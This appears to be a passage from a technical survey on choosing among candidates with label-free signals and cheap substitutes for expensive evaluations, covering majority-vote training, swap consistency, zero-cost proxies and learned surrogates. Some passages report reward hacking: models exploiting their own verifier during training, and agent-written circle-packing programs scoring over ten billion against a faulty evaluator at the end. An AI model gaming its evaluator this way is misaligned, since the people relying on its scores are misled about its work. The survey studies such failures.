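| Consistency under rewording | The answer survives a change of wording or order that should not matter | Errors depend on the wording | The model makes the same error in every wording |
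| Self-written tests | A program passes tests that the model wrote | The tests capture what the user wants | Program and tests share a misreading of the task |
| A language model's judgement | A language model rates the candidate highly | Checking a solution is easier than finding one | The judge has the same blind spots, or rewards style |
| Geometry | Groups are compact and far apart, or outliers stand clear of the rest | The real categories differ in the features measured | The groups reflect something irrelevant |

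Majority voting shows how much depends on the assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula. If a model answers a question N times and each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that more than half are correct is the sum of C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ over all k above N/2. With p = 0.6, this chance is 75 percent for 11 answers and 98 percent for 101. With p = 0.4, it is 25 percent for 11 answers and 2 percent for 101. Voting therefore amplifies whatever the model already tends to say. (When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win with fewer than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer is more common.)

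*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two errors in a majority vote. The sample may be too small to reveal the model's most common answer, or that answer may be wrong, and drawing more samples fixes only the first problem.

### Swap consistency

A label-free signal can look sensible and still carry no information about which answer is right. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give an example in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which describes an experiment at Anthropic where AI agents searched for ways to train a strong language model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents found a method for predicting which of two chat answers, A or B, people prefer. It first trains the strong model on weak labels that appear reliable, then refines it by trial and error. Each round adds a small random change to some of the model's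 parameters, tries the opposite change too, scores both versions on 200 unlabelled pairs of answers, and moves the parameters towards the version that scores better.

The score rewards a model for being confident and for reversing its preference when the answers change places. Let p be the probability the model gives to the first answer being better when A comes first, and q the same probability when B comes first. A model that ignores the order has p = 1 − q. For each pair:

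- consistency = 1 − |p − (1 − q)|
- confidence = |2p − 1|
- fitness = consistency × confidence, averaged over all pairs

The table gives the fitness for five models on a pair in which people prefer A.

| Model | p | q | Consistency | Confidence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certain and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the first answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
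| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans towards A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The signal detects when a model favors whichever answer comes first, but not when it prefers the wrong answer. Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q leaves both factors unchanged, so a model and one with the opposite preferences always receive the same fitness. A model that always prefers the longer answer can also score 1.

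The link to human preferences has to come from the first stage, which trained on the weak labels. Another part of the method has the same ambiguity and resolves it explicitly. It looks for a direction inside the strong model that consistently separates the two answers. Either end of that direction could mean "better", so the method picks the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels.

The complete method recovered 93 percent of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Although the method uses a label-free signal internally, this result can't be credited to a search without labels. The agents could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and they used the scores it returned, which were computed from the true labels, to decide which methods to develop. Wen and colleagues give no score for the method without the swap-consistency stage, so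 that stage's contribution is unknown.

### Choosing an outlier detector

Outlier detection offers a cleaner test, because researchers can use a label-free signal to choose a detector and look at the labels only afterwards. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this on 39 datasets in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*. Their 297 candidates combined eight detection algorithms with various hyperparameter settings. Each candidate scores every data point by how unusual it is.

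Some of the signals judge each detector alone. The Xie–Beni index, borrowed from cluster analysis, splits a detector's scores into the highest ones and the rest, and computes

index = (sum of squared distances from each score to its group's centre) / (n × squared distance between the two centres)

where n is the number of points. A low index means two tight groups far apart. As Ma and colleagues point out, measures of this kind would also approve of a detector that assigns scores of 0 and 1 at random. A related measure, excess mass, rewards detectors whose scores for ordinary points bunch together. A third, IREOS, goes back to the original data and checks whether the points a detector flags are easy to separate from the others.

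The remaining signals use agreement between detectors, assuming that good detectors give similar results and bad ones err in different ways. ModelCentrality, for instance, picks the detector whose ranking of the points is on average most similar to the other detectors' rankings. The table shows the mean average precision of the chosen detectors, which equals 1 when all true outliers rank above all ordinary points. It shows only the best version of a signal when Ma and colleagues tried several.

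| Way of choosing | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Excess mass | 0.322 |
| IREOS | 0.335 |
| Random choice among the 297 | 0.342 |
| Xie–Beni index | 0.354 |
| Agreement with a selected ensemble | 0.371 |
| Agreement with the same algorithm under other settings | 0.384 |
| ModelCentrality | 0.404 |
| Isolation forest with random settings | 0.399 |

None of the signals that judge each detector on its own was significantly better than random choice. The Xie–Beni index failed even though Ma and colleagues used the labels to help it, splitting the scores by the true number of outliers. Agreement between detectors did beat random choice, but it required training 297 detectors and was no better than always using an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest.

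However, the isolation forest baseline depends indirectly on labels. Ma and colleagues singled it out because it had the best average performance on these datasets, which they could measure only with labels. The comparison suggests that experience from earlier labelled problems can help as much as a label-free signal on the current one. Labels for the current dataset would help more, since a random isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th-best candidate, and another algorithm beat it on 28 of the 39 datasets.

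### Choosing a model for shifted data

Under distribution shift, a searcher has labels for one kind of data but needs a model for another, such as photographs from a new camera. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ways of choosing hyperparameters for this situation. The study used seven image datasets, each containing several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and held out one domain as the target.

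With ordinary training, models chosen using validation data from the source domains were about two percentage points less accurate on the target than models chosen using target labels. Choosing models by leaving out each source domain in turn, which imitates the shift, lowered accuracy by about three more points. Much of that further loss came from one artificial dataset in which the relation between colour and label reverses in one domain. Selection with target labels, called oracle selection, was limited to the final model from each training run, so its accuracy isn't an upper limit.

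Unlabelled target data can help predict target accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that, for many shifts, networks' accuracies on the source and target data lie close to a straight line on the probit scale, the same scale that fitted the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests. When they do, the rates at which pairs of networks make the same prediction on the source and target data lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a researcher can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict target accuracy. If the line has a slope of 1 and puts target accuracy 0.4 probit units below source accuracy, a network with 90 percent accuracy on the source should have about 81 percent on the target.

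This assumes that both kinds of points fall on the same line, but the researcher can check only whether the agreement rates form a line. If the line rises and all candidates lie on it, the best candidate on the source data is also the best on the target, so the line predicts the loss of accuracy but doesn't change which candidate is chosen. Signals that might change the choice have a mixed record. In 2022 Musgrave, Belongie and Lim compared eight of them on a million saved models from domain-adaptation experiments, and in many cases a simple baseline did best.

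### Tests that the model writes

When the candidates are programs, a search can run them. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had a language model write both solutions to a programming problem and tests for them. The method groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. A group of 60 programs that passes 5 tests scores 300, while a group of 20 that passes 40 tests scores 800 and wins. A group therefore can't easily win just because many programs share a misreading of the problem, or because they pass a single faulty test.

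On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with hidden tests, a randomly chosen program from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model was correct 47.0 percent of the time, and the program chosen by CodeT was correct 65.8 percent of the time. Oracle selection would reach about 92 percent, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 programs was correct. Selection with the model's self-written tests therefore achieved about two fifths of the possible improvement over random choice.

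Running code provides information that a vote on final answers lacks, because a program that crashes or returns the wrong type fails even if many others resemble it. But the model still supplies the expected output for each test. If the task is to "remove duplicates" and the model's tests wrongly ignore the order of the list, programs that scramble the list may pass.

### A language model as judge

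A judge can also save measurements instead of replacing them. Liang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *I-MCTS*, built an agent that searches a tree of machine-learning pipelines. Before the agent trains anything, a language model reads the proposed solution and estimates its quality. Once the agent has run the pipeline, it combines the estimate with the measured score on labelled development data:

value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × measured score, with α = 0.2 / (visits + 0.2)

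Before any visits, α is 1 and the estimate counts fully. α falls to 0.17 after one visit and 0.04 after five. A wrong estimate can delay a good pipeline or send the search to a bad one, but measurements soon outweigh it.

Liang and colleagues tested the agent with and without the estimate on six tabular datasets. After five runs of the search, the estimate raised the average normalised score from 61.9 to 64.7. After ten, the scores were 66.2 without it and 66.8 with it, a difference that could easily be chance on six datasets. Without the estimate, going from five runs to ten raised the score by 4.3 points, more than the 2.8 points the estimate added at five runs. No version of the agent relied on the estimate alone, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the estimate would work without labelled scores.

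Judgement has worked without that safeguard on a task where answers are very easy to check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Small Qwen3 models were trained with their own verdicts on their solutions as the reward. At around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the models learned to exploit the verifier, but accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The result depended on the judge's ability to follow instructions. A base model improved with only one of two verification prompts, while an instruction-tuned model improved with both, from above 60 percent to over 80 percent.

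### Training on majority votes

A search can also use agreement as a training reward. The candidates are then successive versions of one model, and each update moves the model towards the answers it gives most often. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this to benchmark questions, without using their labels, in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning). They sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct, gave a reward of 1 to matching answers and 0 to the rest, and trained on 32 of the 64.

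The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. It fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on the MATH-500 questions with their true labels produced a very similar learning curve.

The untrained model's majority vote over 64 answers scored 66.4 percent on MATH-500, so voting alone could account for roughly half of the improvement over a single answer. The other half is harder to explain, because a model that only learned to repeat its initial majority votes would score no higher than 66.4 percent.

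Zuo and colleagues point to the accuracy of the rewards as an explanation. On AIME 2024, the vote at first gave the right label for only 37 percent of questions, but 92 percent of the rewards were right because most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and correctly received 0. Suppose that of 64 answers, 11 agree on a wrong number, 3 are correct and 50 are scattered over other wrong numbers. The vote picks the wrong number, but 50 of the 64 rewards, or 78 percent, are still right. The explanation is incomplete, because training in this example reinforces only the 11 wrong answers that agree and gives the 3 correct ones a reward of 0.

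*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better explanation. Each update adds up the effects of many questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. Errors from different questions largely cancel unless they push the model in the same direction, while the contributions of correct labels add up.

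Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models by computing updates from voted and true labels on the same answers. After correction for sampling noise, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. For one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the first batch, but the update still raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of them. They also deliberately flipped some of the true rewards. Flipping each reward at random with probability ε shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its size without changing its direction, so a 30 percent flip rate leaves 40 percent of the update. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, changed the update's direction. For the same reason, averaging the scores of a jury of judges does not remove the errors they share.

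The match holds for single updates along the training path. Over a whole run, training on true labels still ended ahead.

### When the training collapses

Longer training on more questions can give worse results. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With two of the sets, majority-vote training matched the peak accuracy of training on true labels. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while agreement among the model's answers jumped. The peak was 75 percent of the final performance of label-based training. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward because identical answers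 always agree.

He et al. found a similar rise and fall for five label-free rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but did not prevent it. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, since each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself.

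Their theory describes what happens to one question. If a share s of the answers match the majority, fully optimising the reward for one round would raise the share to

s × e^(1/β) / (s × e^(1/β) + 1 − s)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, a share of 40 percent grows to 64 and then to 83 percent, whether the majority answer is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained on 25 questions one at a time, with a reward for confidence, the model's top answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

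This does not explain why the number of questions matters. With 32 or 128 training problems, accuracy stayed stable for 600 steps. With 512 or more, it collapsed in the same number of steps. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the difference as a race. Each question gradually settles on its own majority answer and then stops changing. Meanwhile, any parameter that pushes all questions towards one answer collects reward from all of them at once. More questions slow the first process but not the second. In Ding's model with two possible answers, collapse begins at about

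ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F\*/F)) questions

Here δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, and F is the speed at which a question reinforces its own majority, with F\* as its maximum. For votes among three samples, F = s(1 − s)(2s − 1). If the model initially gives its preferred answer 73 percent of the time instead of 62, it can train on about nine times as many questions before collapsing, and above 79 percent it never collapses. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the mechanism. However, the formula's predictions for individual runs of that Transformer were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

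The starting model matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems. Majority voting helped only a Qwen model that had already received extra mathematical training, and rewarding the model's certainty led to collapse in every setting. But TTRL, by Zuo and colleagues, also improved Llama models, raising one model's average from 26.8 to 35.0 percent. The two results are compatible, because Zuo and colleagues trained on at most a few hundred questions at a time and tested on those same questions, while Rahman and colleagues used more problems and tested on others.

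Some variants make it harder for votes to converge on a wrong answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses votes on reworded questions, and its voting accuracy stayed stable where that of plain majority voting declined sharply. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before its share of the vote grows.

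### What a small labelled set adds

A few labels can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was then close to its best. The held-out set can be this small because the collapse in accuracy is much larger than the sampling error. If a model answers each of the 174 problems once and gets 40 percent right, the standard error is 3.7 points, which would hide a slow decline.

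Two other remedies worked without labels. Taking all the votes from the original model, instead of from the one being trained, kept training stable and gave comparable accuracy. So did training only on the easiest third of the problems, and selecting these by the size of the majority worked about as well as selecting them by true labels. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to forecast, without labels, how much it would gain from training on true labels. But they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1 percent, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

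Labels can also show whether a swap-consistent model is mostly right or mostly wrong, which swap consistency alone cannot. If the model is either 80 percent right or 20 percent right, its majority result on 11 labelled pairs will identify which with 99 percent probability. Choosing between two consistent models that are 80 and 82 percent right would take thousands of labels, unless they disagree on very few pairs.

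Some experiments use labels before the label-free stage begins. Majority-vote training had failed on a Llama model until Rahman and colleagues trained the model on mathematical text and then on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. They had kept only solutions whose final answers were correct.

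## Experiments with cheap substitutes for an expensive evaluation

Some searches can measure ground truth but can afford to do so only a few times. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, give two examples. Simulating five seconds of traffic in a data centre with 6,144 servers takes 11 to 27 hours, and running a physical battery through 100 charging cycles takes about four days. A language model can propose hundreds of candidates in that time, so the search has to score most of them with something cheaper. There are three common substitutes:

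- A *reduced test* runs the real evaluation on fewer examples or for less time.
- A *zero-cost proxy* is a statistic of a neural network that nobody has trained yet.
- A *learned surrogate* is a model fitted to the results of earlier true evaluations, which predicts the results of new ones.

### Rank correlation

Researchers usually judge a substitute by how well it orders the candidates. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of candidates in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's correlation for n candidates without ties is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's rank under the substitute and its rank under the full evaluation. Both measures are 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one.

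| Order by the substitute | Pairs in the right order | Kendall | Spearman | Candidate chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | A, the best |
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | B, the second best |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0.2 | A, the best |

The first two substitutes have the same correlations, but only one of them finds the best candidate. The last substitute also finds it, despite having almost no correlation.

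With more candidates, errors at the top have even less effect on the correlation. If a substitute orders 1,000 candidates perfectly except that it reverses the top ten, it gets 45 of 499,500 pairs wrong. Kendall's tau is still 0.9998, but the search will choose the tenth-best candidate. A high correlation over a whole pool mostly shows that the substitute can tell good candidates from bad ones.

### Fewer test examples

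Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, describes an evolutionary search that can improve the prompts given to a language model. Scoring a prompt on the full validation set takes one run of the model, called a rollout, for each example. LEVI saves rollouts by selecting a few examples that should put the prompts in nearly the same order:

1. A language model writes five deliberately different prompts, and LEVI scores them on every example.
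2. LEVI adds examples to the reduced test one at a time. It always takes the example with the highest value of 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × separation − 0.15 × redundancy, and stops at 30 or 40 examples.
3. The search scores new prompts on the reduced test and returns to the full set only for late-stage selection.

Agreement is the share of prompt pairs that the reduced test ranks in the same order as the full set. Separation is high when the prompts' scores differ on the chosen examples, since an example that every prompt gets right doesn't help rank them. Redundancy is the correlation between the new example's scores and those of the examples already chosen. For 50 new prompts and 150 examples, a reduced test of 35 examples takes 5 × 150 + 50 × 35 = 2,500 rollouts, compared with 7,500 on the full set.

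Tanveer checked the method on 24 prompts and 150 problems from IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. With five prompts for calibration, the other prompts' scores on 35 selected problems had a Spearman correlation of about 0.61 with their full scores. Choosing one typical problem from each cluster gave 0.31, and fitting a weighted sum to random problems gave 0.04. The weighted sum is too easy to beat because it estimates 35 weights from five prompts. Tanveer does not report the natural baseline, a plain average over 35 random problems, so the benefit of careful selection remains uncertain. Five prompts also form only ten pairs, so many different subsets of problems will order them correctly by luck.

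On four prompt-optimisation benchmarks, LEVI's prompts scored 62.0 on average after 2,191 rollouts. GEPA, an earlier optimiser, reached 61.3 after 4,985, and the original prompts scored 48.9. LEVI's lead came from IFBench, where it scored 46.3 to GEPA's 38.6. It was slightly ahead on one other benchmark and two to three points behind on the remaining two. The comparison shows that a search can succeed with 30 or 40 examples. But because the two systems also differ in how they write and store prompts, measuring how the reduced test affected LEVI's scores would require running LEVI with the full set throughout.

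### Shorter training

In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) tested shorter training. Their candidates were programs that alter training images, for instance by cropping or recolouring them, so that a network learns from more varied examples. They scored each program by training a network for one epoch, a single pass through the data. For the ten best programs from each search method, they then trained a new network per program for 20 epochs.

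The Spearman correlation between the one-epoch score and the final accuracy was 0.76 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. It was 0.47 on CIFAR-10 with the MobileNetV2 network, and about zero on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet. Each correlation was computed from 41 to 43 programs, so the two values near zero are uncertain by about ±0.3.

Altering images can slow learning at first and help later. On CIFAR-10, the published method TrivialAugment reached 46.7 percent accuracy after one epoch, compared with 58.3 percent for unaltered images. After 20 epochs, it reached 80.4 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for unaltered images.

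The effect on the search was large. The best of 6,000 randomly assembled programs scored 61.2 percent on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, and the ten retrained programs from that search reached at most 81.2 percent. Ten programs written by the language model OlympicCoder-7B scored no higher than 47.1 percent after one epoch, but the best of them eventually reached 87.3 percent. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to selection bias among thousands of noisy scores. In their control experiment, however, the one-epoch scores of two different networks on the same 6,000 programs correlated at 0.85. Noise would have lowered that correlation, so a consistent preference for fast learning seems the more likely explanation.

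The language model may also have written better programs. It supplied only ten, so the one-epoch score had little or no influence on which ones the researchers retrained. Retraining a random sample of the 6,000 would distinguish between the two explanations, but Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this.

### Statistics of untrained networks

A zero-cost proxy avoids training altogether. It is used in neural architecture search, where each candidate is a design for a network. The computer fills the network with random weights, passes one or a few batches of images through it, and measures how it responds. Lai, Lai and Liu (2026), in *Bi-EZP*, combined four such measurements:

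- *NASWOT* records which units each image switches on. The score is high if different images produce different patterns.
- *MeCo* measures the correlations among a layer's outputs. The score is high if the outputs are not redundant.
- *Sweet-SNIP* multiplies each weight by its gradient (the rate at which the error changes with that weight) and adds up the absolute values. It ignores gradients outside a set range.
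- *SZiCo* divides the average size of each gradient by its variation between batches, so it rewards consistent gradients. It also uses only gradients within the set range.

In Bi-EZP, a language model writes short programs that combine the four numbers into one score, and a numerical optimiser tunes the constants in each program. This requires networks whose trained accuracy is already known. For the NATS-Bench benchmark, Lai and colleagues sampled 1,000 such networks. They tuned the constants on 800 and ranked the programs by Kendall's tau on the other 200. After 20 generations of 20 programs each, they froze the best program and tested it on networks outside the sample.

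The table gives Kendall's tau for several proxies. The NATS-Bench columns cover CIFAR-10 networks that differ in their connections or in their layer sizes. DARTS and Amoeba are two other families of network designs. ECP combines the same four measurements with a fixed type of formula.

| Proxy | NATS-Bench, connections | NATS-Bench, sizes | DARTS | Amoeba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
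| NASWOT | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| MeCo | 0.73 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ECP | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Bi-EZP | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

MeCo is one of the better single proxies for networks that differ in their connections, but it ranks networks of different sizes almost backwards. A search over network sizes that relied on MeCo would do worse than random choice. Training a few networks from the family being searched is enough to reveal such a reversal.

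A tau of 0.81 means that Bi-EZP orders about 90 percent of pairs correctly. In a recorded run on the same task, the best program reached a tau of 0.826 on the 200 networks used to choose it, so selection bias seems to have been small. Frozen programs also worked on other families, with an average tau of 0.515, compared with 0.557 for programs fitted to the family they were tested on.

These correlations cover whole pools of networks, and the benefit was much smaller when Lai and colleagues used the proxy to search for a new network. Their best network had a test error of 2.47 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.52 percent for ECP, a difference of five out of 10,000 test images. The two methods tied on ImageNet. The search took 0.06 days on one graphics processor. That figure excludes the work of finding the proxy and of training the 100 networks from which Bi-EZP learned to score this family.

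### Exploited surrogates

Optimising against a learned surrogate is riskier than using it to rank a fixed list, because the optimiser can move towards the candidates on which the surrogate is most wrong. The 2026 review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* draws the same distinction for scores that predict whether a molecule will bind to its target.

Renz and colleagues tested for this kind of exploitation in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019). Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto describe and reproduce the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022). The experiment used three datasets of 667 to 842 molecules, labelled as active or inactive against a protein. Renz and colleagues split each dataset in half and trained three random forests, which predict by a vote among many decision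 trees. They trained the first two forests on the same half with different random seeds, and the third on the other half. They then used three search algorithms to design molecules that would score well on the first forest.

The optimised score rose throughout, while the two control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the algorithms exploited peculiarities of one model and its training data. They suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising. This requires withholding much of the data from the model that guides the search, which makes that model less accurate.

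Langevin and colleagues asked whether the gap existed before any optimisation. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical variants of those molecules, and scored them all with the three forests. For the molecules that the first forest rated highest, its scores differed by about 0.3 on average from those of the forest trained on the other half. For one protein, EGFR, the top molecules had optimisation scores of 0.5 to 0.6 but control scores below 0.2. During optimisation, the control scores stayed within or above the range expected from these differences.

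They then built two tasks on which the forests agreed from the start, and began the searches from the held-out molecules. The large gap disappeared, so much of the original effect was ordinary selection bias. With as few as 40 active molecules in a dataset, each forest overrated different molecules. The practical problem remains, since the chosen molecules would still disappoint a chemist. The predicted ranges do not rule out some additional exploitation.

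Agreement between the forests also does not prove that a molecule is good. Even when the control scores rose along with the score being optimised, some searches produced implausible structures, such as long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms. All three forests learned from similar molecules described in the same way, so they can make the same mistakes. Docking simulations, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, can also be wrong. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) found that optimising this estimate alone produced heavy, fatty molecules, which tend to dissolve poorly and bind to many proteins.

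Exploitation is a central problem in offline model-based optimisation, where a search must rely on a fixed set of past results. Liu and colleagues demonstrate it with green fluorescent protein, for which laboratory measurements of many variants exist. They trained a surrogate on variants close to the natural protein, froze it, and let a search move further away. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. This fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law, although it is only one example. In 2021 Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed defending against exploitation by training the surrogate to give lower scores to candidates that an optimiser reaches by moving away from the training data.

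### Surrogates that change during the search

If the search can still run some true evaluations, it can use them to correct the surrogate, but having so few makes this difficult. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network in which many computers send data to one receiver. Losses stay low until the traffic exceeds what the network can handle, then jump. The task was to predict the number of senders at which the loss rate reaches 0.5 percent.

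The training set had twelve simulations, with four numbers of senders in each of three network settings. A standard regressor has to locate the jump from four points per setting and learn how it moves from only three settings. A Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs give similar results, tends to smooth the jump away. A random forest averages training results, so it cannot predict that a faster network would move the jump beyond them. A language model instead wrote a formula based on network capacity, so the twelve results were needed only to calibrate it. In eight new settings, the formula misplaced the jump by 0.5 steps on the list of tested sender numbers, compared with 2.1 steps for the best of five standard methods.

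Those twelve simulations formed a regular grid. Twelve results from a search's archive would usually be a worse training set, because the search selects which candidates to evaluate. Many of the results would come from near copies of the best candidate so far, which add little information. The archive would also contain few bad candidates, so the training set might not show where performance collapses. If the surrogate scores a whole region too low, the search evaluates nothing there, and the error persists.

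Janus, the system built by Liu and colleagues, tries to avoid these problems by rewriting its surrogates as the search goes on:

1. A language model writes new candidate programs, starting from parents that have passed a true evaluation.
2. Several surrogates, which are also programs written by the language model, score each candidate. Different surrogates can take the lead in different regions of the search.
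3. At intervals, Janus sends a waiting candidate for true evaluation. It favours high predicted quality, but also uncertainty and novelty, and it sometimes evaluates a candidate that the surrogates have not ranked.
4. Each true result raises or lowers the influence of the surrogates that recommended the candidate.
5. The language model also revises the surrogates. Janus refits them to an archive that deliberately keeps some failures and unusual candidates, and prefers those that best identify the top programs in it.

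A candidate can become the incumbent only after a true evaluation, so overrating a candidate wastes an evaluation but cannot make it the incumbent. The next table shows how many true evaluations Janus needed to reach 99 percent of the final improvement achieved by a similar search without surrogates. Liu and colleagues ran each method three times per task.

| Task | Janus | Search without surrogates |
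|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 32 | 82 |
| Managing a network queue | 100 | 222 |
| Routing light on a chip | 40 | 48 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 3 | 15 |
| Restocking perishable goods | 5 | 29 |

The average saving was 59 percent, and Janus finished ahead on all five tasks. On the last two tasks, it reached the target before its surrogates had more than a handful of results to learn from. Most of the saving on those two tasks probably came from the language model's prior knowledge or from luck, rather than from revising the surrogates. Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per true evaluation, which matters little if an evaluation takes ten hours. The "true" evaluations were themselves simulations, and the battery score used another model to predict battery life from 30 simulated cycles.

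A weaker surrogate, a Gaussian process that compared candidates by the similarity of their code, did worse than the search without surrogates on four of the five tasks. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing Janus's surrogates by their rank correlation over the whole archive, without extra weight on the top candidates. The final improvement fell from 656 to 405 percent on the chip task and from 6.0 to 5.8 percent on the queue task. One would expect the larger drop if errors among the top candidates matter most, although the 656 percent figure varied by about 120 points between runs.

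### How to spend a few true evaluations

The simplest plan is to search with the substitute alone and then run the true evaluation on its top k candidates, much like submitting several scripts on Kaggle. The table shows how much this can help under the normal model from the theory section, assuming 1,000 candidates and exact true evaluations. It gives the approximate quality of the final choice, in standard deviations above the average candidate. The best candidate in the pool would be at 3.2.

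| Correlation between substitute and quality | Substitute alone | Best of its top 5 | Best of its top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Even a mediocre substitute is useful if a few true evaluations follow, but computing the substitute scores also takes time. Shrestha and colleagues' 6,000 one-epoch tests on CIFAR-10 took about 72 hours of computing, enough for 300 full training runs. With a correlation near zero between the one-epoch and full-training scores, fully training 300 random programs would have found one about 2.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.5 for the best of the ten they retrained.

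Checking only the k candidates with the best proxy scores fails when all k share a flaw. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) describes searches in which none of the top 100 molecules could be synthesised. Checking those 100 would only have revealed the failure, but adding a rough penalty for difficult synthesis to the search objective produced feasible molecules. Choosing the k candidates from different families would also reduce the risk of a shared flaw.

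Refitting the surrogate during the search can reveal a shared flaw while there is still time to look elsewhere, and the results of Janus support doing so when the surrogate is good. But refitting also uses evaluations on candidates that later ones will surpass. It helps less when the search covers a fixed list, because better predictions cannot lead to candidates outside the list.

Reserving some evaluations for the final choice is most useful when the search has used a reduced test or when true evaluations are noisy. LEVI needs such a reserve because it compares prompts on 30 or 40 examples. In Janus's queue task, every candidate faced the same six short traffic simulations, so the winner may have won partly because it suited those simulations. Running the last few candidates on fresh traffic would show whether it did. If the true evaluation is exact and the search has already applied it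 to every finalist, repeating it adds nothing, and the reserve is better used on new candidates.

None of these studies compares the three plans with the same budget. Whichever plan is used, it makes sense to evaluate a few randomly chosen candidates first, to see whether the substitute works at all. With ten candidates, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is roughly 0.4. That is too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.6, but this sample would usually be enough to reveal a proxy that ranks candidates backwards, as MeCo did.

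## Case reports of searches that exploited their evaluator

A proxy score can mislead a search by predicting the true evaluation badly, but the true evaluation can also be faulty. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, had language-model agents write programs that pack 26 circles into a unit square, and scored each program by the sum of the radii. Some programs scored more than ten billion, even though the circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, which limits the sum to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The best valid packings reached 2.636.

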